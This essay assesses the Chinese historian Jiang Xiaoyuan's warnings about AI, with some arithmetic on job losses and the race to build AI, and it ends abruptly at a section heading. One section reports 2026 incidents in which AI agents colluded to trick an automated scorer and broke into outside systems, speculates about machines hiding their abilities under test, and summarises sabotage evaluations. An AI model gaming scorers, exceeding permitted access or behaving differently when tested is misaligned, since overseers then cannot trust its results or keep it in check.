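# Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings about artificial intelligence

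## Who is Jiang Xiaoyuan, and why does he distrust technological optimism?

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he was dean of the School of History and Culture of Science (科学史与科学文化研究院) from at least April 2015 until at least July 2017. Since at least 2015 he has argued in the Chinese press that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers human civilisation. In 2017 he told a Shanghai audience that some technologies should be stopped before they grow. He considers AI and biological engineering the two most dangerous things people are now doing.

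Jiang doubts the safety and worth of AI. He questions whether powerful machines would leave people better off and whether anyone ought to build them, and he finds machines more frightening the more capable they are. Unlike the many skeptics who think a machine that imitates people can never overtake them, he thinks this could happen. When the reporter Liu Liyuan (2015) asked him about it for the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao, in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), he replied that the machines of the day were still far behind people, but that he did not accept "never".

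### The setting, and some terms

Jiang issued his warnings as AI was moving from specialist journals into newspapers. The British physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that an AI equal to human intelligence could escape control and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution limited humans. Wenhui Bao (2017) noted that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov had lost to the computer Deep Blue twenty years earlier. Computers took longer to master Go, an East Asian game with far more possible positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 an improved version beat China's Ke Jie by three games to none.

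The loss to AlphaGo stung in China and set off a rush of investment. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, thought the program had more commercial than scientific value, and observed that Chinese companies set up AI departments only after they had seen it succeed. Opinion about AI was divided. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) ("Polarised views on whether AI will threaten humanity") was prompted by a column that the investor Kai-Fu Lee had published in *The New York Times* that June. Lee, who ran an AI institute himself, thought AI was advancing much faster than people realised, and that the chief threat lay in its effects on the world economy and on the balance of power between countries. Alarm about AI in the summer of 2017 therefore came from investors as well as critics.

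Two terms recur in these arguments. The Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing, judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People often describe it as the last of three stages. The first is weak or narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising faces, and the second is strong or general AI, which matches people at all kinds of tasks. Jiang used this scheme in 2015, when he told Liu that the step from weak to strong AI might take decades, while forecasts for the step from strong AI to superintelligence ran from two years to thirty. He thought that if people lost control, the loss would begin with strong AI and be complete by the time of superintelligence.

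The figures Jiang passed on were other people's guesses, and the series of stages behind them is also open to dispute. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI"), Yang Qingfeng (2025), who works on the ethics of technology at Fudan, objects to treating the stages as one smooth ascent. Yang finds breaks in the progression, including the point where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. If Yang is right, forecasts of the years between stages wrongly assume continuous progress, and Jiang's figures deserve little weight. The break should not reassure anyone who shares Jiang's fear, since an agent can do harm that no user intended.

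Jiang's view of the speed of technological progress is close to that of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known technological optimist of the period. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence by 2045. He based the date on his law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress compounds because a more developed society has a greater capacity to develop further. In Liu's summary of the book, the pace of progress in 2000 was five times the average for the twentieth century, and the twenty-first century would bring a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. Jiang could reject Kurzweil's optimism without refuting any of these claims, because fast progress is good news only to someone who already believes that its results will be good.

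### Danger as a part of judging science

That belief is Jiang's real target, and it extends well beyond AI. On 8 July 2017 he took part in a public debate with Wei, the brain scientist Lin Longnian and the sociologist Yu Hai, which Wenhui Bao printed ten days later as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017) ("Artificial intelligence: sprint for originality, brake for ethics"). Jiang said there that people used to think of science and technology as boundlessly good, even perfect, but now have to consider their dangers too. When he questioned Wei, he accepted the label "technological pessimist" without complaint.

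In Chinese as in English, science is often called a double-edged sword. Jiang said that the two edges were becoming less and less alike, and that the harmful one was growing. This is a stronger claim than that science can do harm, which many people who are not pessimists would accept. People who use the phrase usually share the view Lin defended in the debate, that whoever wields the sword is to blame for any injury.

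This may mean that science as a whole now does more harm than good. To show that, Jiang would have to weigh the damage against vaccines, sanitation and cheap food, which he did not do on stage. Or it may mean that the worst harm a technology could do is now greater. This second reading is much easier to defend. Nuclear weapons might end civilisation in an afternoon, which no eighteenth-century tool could have done. Ordinary gains, however many, do not obviously make up for a loss from which nobody recovers. Jiang's examples, AI and the atomic bomb, also fit the second reading better.

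Jiang opposes what Chinese scholars call scientism (科学主义), the belief that science can solve every human problem and is always good. They were debating it long before AlphaGo. In *概论科学主义与反科学主义* ("On scientism and anti-scientism"), Xiao Xianjing (2002) described one camp that wanted China to promote scientism vigorously because its science was still undeveloped, and another that considered the word pejorative and wanted to criticise what it stood for.

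By the time of the AI debates, the camps had acquired institutions. Wu Guosheng (2016), in *当代中国的科学传播* ("Science communication in contemporary China"), traced the official tradition of science popularisation to the China Association for Science and Technology, the state-backed body that leads it. Wu, then a philosopher at Peking University, characterised that tradition by its service to the state, its stress on usefulness, and its scientism. He wrote that its main challengers were historians and philosophers of science, and that it had been losing ground for about twenty years. Jiang belongs by profession to the challengers, and he explicitly rejects scientism in his remark about a science once thought perfect. The division between the camps was not strict, however. *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报), one of the association's own journals, reprinted Liu's article later in 2015, in a special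 issue for the World Robot Conference.

This older quarrel both helps and hurts Jiang's credibility. He already had a settled view of technology and applied it to AI, rather than taking fright at a Go program. But someone who expects science to bring danger will tend to find it in whatever science produces next, so his general view cannot replace an argument about AI in particular.

### Sorting technologies

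A pessimist who condemned all technology alike would have little to offer a government or a laboratory. Jiang does draw distinctions. His book *今天让科学做什么* ("What should we let science do today?"), which was new in 2017, divides science and technology into four types. In the debate he named two of them, both for work that people dispute:

- controversial work that there is no need to do;
- controversial work that, for now, people have no choice but to do.

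Jiang counted AI as unavoidable work, with the atomic bomb as his model. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was studying such a weapon, which helped bring about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Late in life, Einstein signed a manifesto against nuclear arms. In Jiang's reading, Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had backed it only because he felt he had to.

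As the example shows, the scheme separates whether a technology is good from whether it is necessary, two questions that enthusiasm for technology tends to merge. A country can build a weapon to match an enemy's without believing that the weapon is good. The words "for now" matter because a need created by a rival's programme can end if the rival stops, and the same work then becomes both controversial and unnecessary. So Jiang does not contradict himself when he calls AI a menace but accepts that China will keep developing some of it.

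Jiang's two categories describe a choice well after it has been made, but they give little help in making it. Controversy is a poor measure of danger, because people may argue for years over something harmless and hardly notice something dangerous. The test of necessity is worse, because it depends on who applies it. Any ministry or company that wants to build something can say that it has no choice, and will often believe it.

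### *Nature* and the prestige of science

Jiang, a historian of science, came to the subject of AI through his research on science fiction. During that research, he and his colleague Mu Yunqiu noticed that *Nature*, the British scientific weekly, printed science fiction stories. From 2013 they published a series of papers on the journal, and later a book, *Nature杂志与科幻百年* ("*Nature* and a century of science fiction"). Jiang told The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site, that they had never set out to study *Nature* itself. The early papers used these stories, the most extreme example of the journal's non-academic writing, to show Chinese readers how mixed its contents were.

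In later papers, the pair challenged *Nature*'s prestige. While reading the journal's fiction, they had come across an article by Eugene Garfield, the American who devised the impact factor, a score based on how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, and they decided to investigate further. In a February 2017 lecture, *我们不能再跪拜影响因子了* ("We can no longer kneel to the impact factor"), Jiang (2017) described the score's effects in China. Around 2007, he said, a single paper in *Nature* could earn its author a bonus of 250,000 to 300,000 yuan at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at some universities. In the 2016 figures, *Nature* ranked ninth among 8,778 indexed journals, and since most of the others in the top twenty were specialist titles, many people concluded that it was the leading journal in the world. Jiang attributed this reputation partly to marketing in the 1990s, when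 *Nature* sent Chinese scientists free copies and e-mailed them summaries in Chinese.

He also stressed that the impact factor is a private commercial product and that journals can manipulate it. This research is not evidence about the safety of AI, but it helps explain how he deals with scientists. After years of studying the commercial side of scientific reputation, he is unlikely to drop a question because an eminent researcher assures him that the problem is under control.

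### Science fiction as evidence

The same research gave Jiang an unusual source of evidence in science fiction. By April 2015 he and Mu had just finished translating a selection of the *Nature* stories, about ten of which concerned AI. Most of those had absurd endings and an undertone of worry. To explain this, Jiang told Liu that in the West, science fiction writers and frontier researchers seem to have an unwritten rule that fiction should question the research and imagine the bad futures that might follow from it. He added that the *Nature* writers were not outsiders and that their work was in step with current Western science fiction.

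Liu concluded from the stories that the fear of AI had some basis. But Jiang's own premise weakens that inference. If writers follow a rule that fiction should imagine bad outcomes, they will produce gloomy stories about AI whether or not it is dangerous, and ten unhappy endings are evidence of the rule rather than of danger. For a historian, the stories are still good evidence of what an educated public was worrying about at a given date, and for that purpose it matters that the authors were typical of the genre.

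Jiang also uses fiction as a tool for thinking. Discussing how strong AI might turn into superintelligence, he pointed to *Lucy*, a 2014 film about a woman whose mental powers suddenly multiply. Although the film is about a human brain, he used Lucy's progress to illustrate the change he had in mind, in which knowledge grows very fast past a certain threshold. The example makes his idea clearer but no more likely, and it rests on the myth that people use only a small part of their brains. Fiction is more useful when it describes a kind of failure that engineers had not considered, because they can then check whether their own designs allow it. In the 2017 debate, the computer scientist Wei also drew on fiction, using two films about robots to argue for a limit on AI research.

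Jiang admitted to Liu in 2015 that nobody had yet seen in real life the kind of danger imagined in science fiction. This did not reassure him, because he doubted people would recognise the first case when it came.

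## What dangers does he see in AI, and do his arguments hold?

Most of what Jiang has said about dangerous machines comes from Liu's 2015 article, where two doubters spoke alongside him. Li Jie ran a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati. Chen Zifu, a computer scientist by training, was a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university. Liu sorted the worries about AI into three levels. The first was that people might misuse the technology or suffer from its faults. The second was that they might rely on computers until they lost control of their decisions and the meaning of their lives. The third was that the machines might turn against them. Nearly all of Jiang's remarks in the article concern the third level. He added an argument about jobs in 2017.

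### Can a creation surpass its maker?

Jiang argued that no theorem shows a creation cannot surpass its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He was replying to skeptics who think an imitation can never exceed its original.

He is right about the logic, but children are a poor example because parents do not design their children's brains. Deep Blue is a better example, since the engineers who built it could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. That one case refutes the rule, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence in this century or later.

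Li and Chen had other objections. Li accepted that AI can learn, but only within its program and the field people assign it, because people write the software and software does not think. He also thought that nobody could program inspiration, and that a machine might beat one person but was unlikely to beat the combined wisdom of a society. Chen argued that human knowledge depends on feeling and will, including religious faith and ties to a group. Liu added that people learn a great deal by having a body, such as how to stay upright on two legs, and that programmers cannot easily write this knowledge down for a computer.

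Chen also doubted that engineers could copy the brain. By Liu's figures, it has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and each synapse changes state 10 to 100 times a second, for a total of at least 10^15 changes a second. Biologists did not yet understand even a roundworm with 302 neurons. The brain runs on about 25 watts, according to Wei's 2017 lecture. Chen thought it used so little energy partly because it discards most options at once, while a robot would calculate them one after another. He expected a computer with the processing power of 10 billion neurons or more to have problems with heat.

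All this makes copying a brain look very hard, but it counts against Jiang only if there is no other way to build a capable machine. In the 2017 debate, Wei recalled that earlier AI researchers had hoped to ignore the brain, as aircraft designers had stopped imitating birds, and that their logic-based programs had failed on complex problems. Yet he also said that deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, resembled the brain only loosely. Deep learning later produced the powerful systems of the 2020s, so the difficulty of copying a brain did not stop people from building them.

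### What the board-game program had not learned

Jiang's best example was a board-game program on his own computer. It kept improving by studying strong players' games on the internet, until his win rate fell below 20%. Then he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) that was missing from the online databases, and used it to raise his win rate to 70%.

That is a very large jump. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player whose chance of winning is *p* leads the opponent by 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points. Leaving draws aside, a 20% chance puts Jiang 241 points behind the program and a 70% chance puts him 147 points ahead. One old line gained him at least 388 points, roughly the difference between a good club player and a master, though he had not improved in any other respect.

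A program trained on recorded games learns which moves tend to succeed in positions like the ones it has seen. Its estimates are poor for kinds of positions that rarely appear in the records, and its good results elsewhere don't reveal this weakness. Wei drew a similar lesson from AlphaGo. Go has a regular board, clear rules and a huge number of recorded games, and a method that works under those conditions may fail when any of them is missing.

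But the example does not prove that machines can never cope with novelty. It is one man's recollection, with no count of the games, and the weakness came from this program's source of data. AlphaGo, as Wei explained, also trained by playing against itself, keeping the moves that worked and rejecting those that led to heavy losses. A program of that kind could find the Ming line without any record of it. Phoenix Technology reported that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the same distinction at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, between machines that absorb human data and machines that learn from their own experience, and gave AlphaGo as an example of the second kind.

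Jiang, however, said that a programmer could add a rule telling the program in the story to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. But he would be frightened if a program came up with such a rule on its own, though he conceded that evidence of this would be hard to find. This is probably the wrong test, because AlphaGo learned from its defeats by a rule that people had written and still played moves its makers had not foreseen. AlphaGo's example also weakens Li's reply. People write the training software, but they do not write, and often cannot predict, everything a system does after training.

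### Would anyone notice a rebellion?

Jiang argued that nobody can know when a breakthrough will come, and that it might come soon. The history of AI shows that breakthroughs are hard to predict, but most of the wrong forecasts were too early. In his lecture, Wei listed several, including Turing's expectation that a program would pass his test by 2000 and the chess champion that researchers promised in the 1960s, which arrived thirty years late. Unpredictability is a good reason to prepare early, but it does not make an early breakthrough more likely.

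Jiang worried more that people would not recognise a rebellion in time. He imagined that rebellious machines would agree never to pass the Turing test, to avoid alarming people. He made the same suggestion in 2017. He also thought the internet had made such machines more dangerous. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot's intelligence is limited because its brain must fit inside its body and engineers can shrink the parts only so far. Networked robots escape this limit, and Jiang pictured a single intelligence commanding thousands of computers.

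No result could count against the Turing-test conjecture, because a machine that fails may be failing on purpose and one that passes may not be part of the plot. In 2015 there was a much simpler explanation for programs that failed the test, that they were not good enough. The machines also did not hide their ability once they improved. Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* ("Surprising advances in generative AI prompt amazement and worries"), reported that many users thought ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had passed the test and made it obsolete.

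The more general idea that a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test deserves to be taken seriously. Two incidents in July 2026 are relevant to this idea and to Jiang's other two fears.

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. Some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most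 common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

Parts of this come close to what Jiang imagined. The agents organised themselves without permission and tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Some even deliberately ended their own attempts to gather information for the group, which is similar to failing a test by agreement. But they were scheming to get better marks, the reverse of the purpose Jiang gave them. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and they left their reasons in writing where investigators could read them. An ordinary wish to score well was enough to produce a conspiracy, although Jiang assumed that one needs hostile machines. This is arguably more worrying, because a laboratory cannot prevent such a conspiracy merely by declining to build malicious machines.

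The incident most strongly supports what he says about networks. Liu's article described four robots in a simulated hospital that shared a map through a server. Eleven years later, more than fifty agents were posting within hours of the first message, and one passed its work to another that had a larger budget. Li's comparison between one machine and a whole society is much weaker once machines can pool their work too. But the agents still ran on hardware that people owned and could switch off, so escaping the limits of a body did not make them independent.

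The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, three days earlier, in 19 instances across 122 attempts, without success or any known harm. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Jiang was right that people can be slow to notice such things, but they were not too late to respond in either case.

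On 23 October AISI published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had behaved in this way. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, and their output more often identified the scenario as a test. They may have behaved better because they had better values, or only because they were better at recognising tests. This finding comes closest to supporting Jiang's conjecture but falls short, because a machine intent on concealment would not reveal that it had recognised the test.

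Tests designed to catch sabotage have given milder results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models and found no confirmed sabotage. When AISI later tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Yet AISI has warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss this. This is a version of Jiang's suspicion that researchers can investigate, because they can try to build tests in which sabotage looks certain to succeed.

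The July incidents also count against a newer version of the embodiment argument. At a conference that Fudan University reported on in 2025, the philosopher Young E. Rhee of Dongguk University argued that goals come from lived experience, not abstract programming. He used this to challenge the fear that a superintelligence would eliminate people for the sake of efficiency. But OpenAI's agents, which had no bodies and little that anyone would call lived experience, pursued a harmful goal for days.

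### Feelings and memories

Jiang thought machines might also come to feel. He said a chat program that can put a customer at ease must understand something about emotion. He saw no unbridgeable gap between intelligence and emotion, and supposed emotion might appear once a system became complex enough.

This is his weakest argument. A doctor can recognise a patient's pain and relieve it without sharing it, so understanding an emotion is different from having one. Complexity alone would not give a machine emotions either, since the weather is very complex and nobody thinks it has feelings. Jiang could reply that nobody knows how the brain produces feeling, so nobody can rule it out in a machine. That is fair, but it shows only that a machine might have feelings.

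Opinion remains split on whether AI is conscious. In *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), Lin Zuoquan (2025) of Peking University cites surveys in which the public generally thought chatbots were conscious and experts generally did not. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute conversation with Huang Tiejun"), Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that AI had not developed consciousness in the narrow human sense, but that its behaviour already resembled a conscious response.

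Chen thought emotion was very hard to reproduce in machines, but he still told Liu that he found it frightening not to know what machines would learn or how they would use it. He pointed out that human values conflict, and that nobody can control which of them a machine will form from human knowledge. This is a better argument for Jiang's case than Jiang's own, because it holds whether or not the machine feels anything.

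At the 2017 event, a man from the aerospace industry asked Jiang whether people and machines might evolve together. Jiang answered that a person joined to a machine could have their thoughts manipulated. People know who they are through their memories, he argued, so if someone could implant memories, they might no longer know who they are. He concluded that merging with machines might be only a gentle way of being wiped out. His fear of manipulation is reasonable for any device that can write to the brain. His conclusion goes too far, since someone with a few false memories has been deceived but still exists.

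### Are the new jobs among the 90%?

Jiang's argument about work applies even if AI never rebels. He said in the debate that when the public worries about unemployment, AI experts reply that a new technology destroys old jobs and creates new ones. The same experts say that AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs, so he asked whether the new jobs are part of that 90%.

Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs, and employers automate the 900 that machines can do. Then 900 new jobs appear, but they are just as easy to automate, so employers automate 810 of them. That leaves people with 100 + 90 = 190 jobs. About four-fifths of the town's workers are now unemployed, even though it gained a new job for every old one it lost.

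If every lost job produces *r* new ones, people eventually hold 100 / (1 − 0.9*r*) jobs. With *r* = 1, the total climbs slowly back towards 1,000, reaching only about 520 after six rounds of new jobs. With *r* = 0.5, it never passes 182. So the experts do not contradict themselves, but Jiang has found a serious gap in their reassurance. They would need to say how many new jobs will appear, how quickly, and how many of them machines will be unable to do.

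His question assumes that new jobs will resemble the old ones, but they may not, since some will arise where machines are weak. If machines could do only 20% of the new jobs in the example, people would fill the other 720, and 820 of the 1,000 workers would have jobs.

The 90% is also an estimate of what machines *can* do. An employer may keep a worker because the machine costs more, because customers prefer a person or because the law requires one. If the town's employers automated only half of the old and new jobs that machines could do, about 800 people would still have work after the first round of new jobs.

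A personnel manager in the audience described a real case, which Wenhui Bao printed. Robot arms had cut a workshop at a solar-panel factory in Hangzhou from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency had risen, and the company now wanted workers who could program and read equipment data. Wei called such changes the growing pains of industry. He pointed out that many factories ran short of workers every Spring Festival, when migrant workers went home, and that factories in Zhejiang were eager to automate. If the Hangzhou factory had trouble filling some of its posts, the loss of 220 posts need not have put 220 people out of work. That summer, Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote more generally in *Science and Technology Review* that workers had changed roles rather than lost their jobs to AI, and that people still had to supervise it. That may describe the 80 who stayed in Hangzhou,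 but it does not account for the others.

Generative AI has since also weakened the hope that displaced workers can move into skilled jobs. The Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb said in Wenhui Bao in January 2024 that earlier computers had replaced typists and cashiers while making educated workers more productive, whereas AI was starting to take over work done by high earners. He still thought it unrealistic to automate every job, because AI usually helps with the tedious parts of one. By 2026 AI could do more of a job. Yin Qi, who chairs the AI company StepFun, said at the July conference that AI had gone from tasks lasting seconds to working alone for tens of hours, Phoenix Technology reported. 智东西 quoted Huang's forecast that robots might match people at everyday work within two or three years. Both men lead organisations that develop such systems, so they may be too optimistic. If they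 are roughly right, the 90% figure that Jiang took from the experts looks less far-fetched than it did in 2017, though it is still unclear how much of that work employers will hand over.

Jiang said that mass unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable, and that AI might eventually destroy humanity. He told the personnel manager that people without work might live in comfort or turn to creative pursuits, but might also spend their unlimited time storing up discontent. His fear of unrest is reasonable, but whether the instability becomes irreversible depends a good deal on whether people lose their incomes along with their jobs, and a government can do something about that. Nothing supports his final step, from unrest to the destruction of humanity, because the anger of unemployed people does not give a machine a motive to kill. To supply one, Jiang has to return to the hostile machines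 of 2015.

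## What did he want done, and how did scientists answer him?

Jiang said what he wanted done about these dangers in a debate on 8 July 2017, before an audience of more than 300. The debate closed a Wenhui Bao lecture series on four unknown frontiers: space, the poles, the deep sea and the internet. Wei opened with a lecture on AI twenty years after Deep Blue. Jiang then joined him on stage with Lin, who studied the brain at East China Normal University. Yu, a sociologist at Fudan, moderated.

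In the exchange that Wenhui Bao printed, Jiang made four proposals:

- People should stop some technologies at the source, because science and technology can bring danger.
- They should think through the dangers of AI before deciding whether to develop it, as anyone should before raising a tiger.
- Local governments should not encourage industrial robots that only cut costs, though they can consider robots that upgrade production technology.
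- If China develops military AI, it should do so in the spirit of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), the programme that gave it nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

Jiang's most modest proposal was about robots. He said that China led the world in using them, and that encouraging their use before society was ready for mass unemployment might do more harm than good. Companies could still buy whatever machines they liked, but without official encouragement. The proposal would be hard to apply because many robots both cut costs and improve the product, and a company that wanted a subsidy would naturally emphasize the improvement.

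### The tiger and the traffic light

Jiang led up to the tiger by questioning Wei, whose lecture had included a slide on driverless cars. When such a car causes an accident, a court may have nobody to convict. Jiang asked what Wei could do about such harms. Wei answered that researchers still understood them poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that, and Wei said he did.

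Wei gave the example of a car's camera, which can mistake other red and green objects for a traffic light. One solution is to give every crossing an internet address, so that an approaching car can look up the colour of the light. Anyone who hacked the site could change the signal and cause a crash. But Wei said that a designer who sees that nobody has tried the method will want to try it.

Jiang replied that he had long compared AI to raising a tiger. He said people tell themselves the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the dangers before deciding whether to keep one. Wei said that while risks are small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether a technology is challenging and feasible.

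Wei acknowledged risks including monopoly, unemployment, loss of privacy and loss of control in his lecture, which Wenhui Bao printed on 19 July, a day after its account of the debate. But he thought the machines of 2017 were very limited. He said a computer could solve equations easily but would fail at the old school puzzle about a cage of chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs, because the puzzle is stated in words. A program that took the mathematics paper of China's university entrance examination that June scored 105 out of 150, and Wei blamed word problems for many of the lost marks. He compared intelligence to an iceberg, with nine-tenths of it still hidden from researchers. If he was right, stopping would have meant giving up real benefits to avoid a remote danger. Engineers also learn a good deal about how a technology fails by building it.

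Wei's own example weakens this defence, because he could explain how hackers would abuse the traffic-light system even though no one had built it. His rule also applies only while the risk is small or controllable, and researchers absorbed in whether something is feasible are badly placed to notice when that changes. Programs now solve the chicken puzzle easily, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. By Wei's standard, the case for carrying on is weaker than it was in 2017.

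The tiger comparison is also flawed, because everyone knows what a tiger cub grows into, while the people on stage disagreed about what AI would become. Jiang's advice about timing still holds, since people who don't know whether AI will become dangerous have good reason to find out before developing it further.

In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, also compared AI to a tiger cub, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He said that anyone who keeps a tiger must either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and that people have no way to get rid of AI. Jiang's advice suits someone who has not yet brought the cub home. If Hinton is right, people already have, so Jiang's question comes too late for AI as a whole, but they can still ask it about each new use. In *The “Possibility”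 and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang similarly propose an assessment before the decision, followed by adaptive regulation and a review at each stage. For a technology whose dangers emerge gradually, that would work better than a single decision at the start.

### A law against machine consciousness

Yu raised the example of cloning, which already had ethical limits, and asked whether scientists should consider consequences or put truth above everything. Wei thought the laws on cloning set a good example. He said researchers who imitate the brain had moved from calculation to reasoning and memory, and might have to slow down or stop once they got to consciousness. Wei would not hold back driverless cars, but he named something specific to forbid, which Jiang had not done.

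Wei based his case for this limit on two films. In *I, Robot*, a company wants to destroy the only robot that has become self-aware and dreams. In *A.I.*, as Wei told it, a robot boy who replaces a couple's lost son outlives them and sinks himself in the sea from grief. The conscious machine suffers in both stories. That is a reason not to create something that can be hurt, but it does not show that consciousness makes a machine dangerous. People could see that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face without deciding whether the agents were conscious.

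The limit would also be hard to enforce. A law on cloning can forbid a procedure that an inspector can recognise, but scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Wei himself told the audience that consciousness emerges from a whole system, and that taking the system apart might not be enough to explain it. Lawmakers would have to forbid something easier to identify, such as giving a machine the goal of preserving itself. Lin unintentionally suggested this when an audience member asked about uploading minds. He said that a conscious robot whose makers gave it the goal of preserving its own body would do all it could to survive. Inspectors could look for that goal where engineers had written it in, though a system might also acquire it in training.

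Lin did not accept Wei's limit. He expected conscious robots to become a major research direction and was sure many countries would spend heavily on them.

### Who is to blame for the harm?

Lin also gave the fullest defence of scientists. He said science will always be a double-edged sword, but the people who use it cause the harm, not the scientists. Researchers in his own field kill animals to study their brains. He argued that Jiang's reasoning would make that evil too, yet the knowledge can save patients with brain diseases. He added that fearing science does not help a nation survive, and that society will not stand still because people are afraid.

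Lin's argument has considerable merit. Scientists often cannot foresee how others will use a discovery, and making them answer for every use would stop most research. But even if users deserve all the blame, a society still has to decide what to make available to them. Governments restrict the sale of explosives, for example, without blaming chemists. Lin's division of responsibility also fails when a system causes harm that no user wanted. His example from animal research supports Jiang, because many countries require a committee to weigh the suffering against the benefit before an experiment begins. Jiang wanted people to do much the same with AI.

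Li Siwen, a reporter for Wenhui Bao, asked Lin why he expected the good to outweigh the harm. Lin answered that humanity was unlikely to destroy itself, since people had invented weapons of mass destruction and survived, and earlier extinctions had come from the environment. This is weak evidence because only survivors can look back on their own record, and they will find no extinction in it however close they came. Earlier species also had no means of destroying themselves in a day.

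Another questioner drew Lin and Jiang into an argument about truth. Lin said that philosophy gives way wherever science can test an idea by experiment. Jiang cited Hawking's late book *The Grand Design* for the view that people only ever have pictures of the world, several of which may be equally legitimate. Most of this has little to do with AI, but Lin's reliance on experiment has a limit that matters here, because nobody could use the result of an experiment that destroyed humanity. People have to reason about that risk beforehand, with all the uncertainty that Lin disliked in philosophy.

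### If China stops, others will not

The debate turned when Yu said that if AI ended in human extinction, it would violate the highest principle, existence. Lin replied that this outcome was not certain, and gave equal odds of people wiping out the machines and the machines wiping out people. Jiang asked why anyone should build them in that case, and called for stopping some technologies at the source.

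Lin answered that if China did not develop AI, American and British scientists would still press ahead, and China would end up as it had been a century earlier, backward and beaten (落后挨打), or even destroyed. The phrase recalls the foreign invasions China suffered from the Opium Wars onwards, so for a Chinese audience this was a lesson from national history as well as a forecast. Jiang conceded the point. He said that if we don't do it, others will, and he classed AI as work that people cannot avoid for now.

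Lin's 50% was probably a quip, but it shows what the race argument leaves out. If the machines wipe out humanity, the winner of the race dies with the loser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a disaster would cost every country 100 points. The chance of it is 20% if one country builds advanced AI and 25% if two countries race. Falling behind costs 10 points, and getting ahead gains 10. China's expected losses are then:

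| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| **China stops** | 0 | 30 |
| **China builds** | 10 | 25 |

If the rival builds, China loses less by building too, as Lin said. If the rival stops, though, China does best by stopping as well. Two countries that race lose 25 points each, when they would lose nothing if both stopped. The race argument therefore counts against stopping alone, not against stopping together. But if the chance of disaster is only about 1%, China does better by building whether or not its rival does. An agreement to stop would then save each country only about one point, and each could gain more than that by breaking it.

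Jiang's concession defeats his call to stop AI if he meant that China should stop by itself. It weakens his advice on factory robots much less, because he said China was already ahead there, although foreign manufacturers with cheaper goods could still put pressure on it. The concession most weakens his tiger comparison, which he made afterward, because it is odd to tell people to decide whether to raise a tiger that they have no choice but to raise. That choice makes sense only for particular uses of AI that a country could do without.

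He could also have asked whether the rival was really as close as it seemed. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, describes such a mistake. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pushed for a rapid build-up. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Lin was right that scientists abroad would carry on with AI, but a government cannot judge from that alone how far they have got with any particular weapon, or how fast it needs to move.

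### What Einstein's example supports

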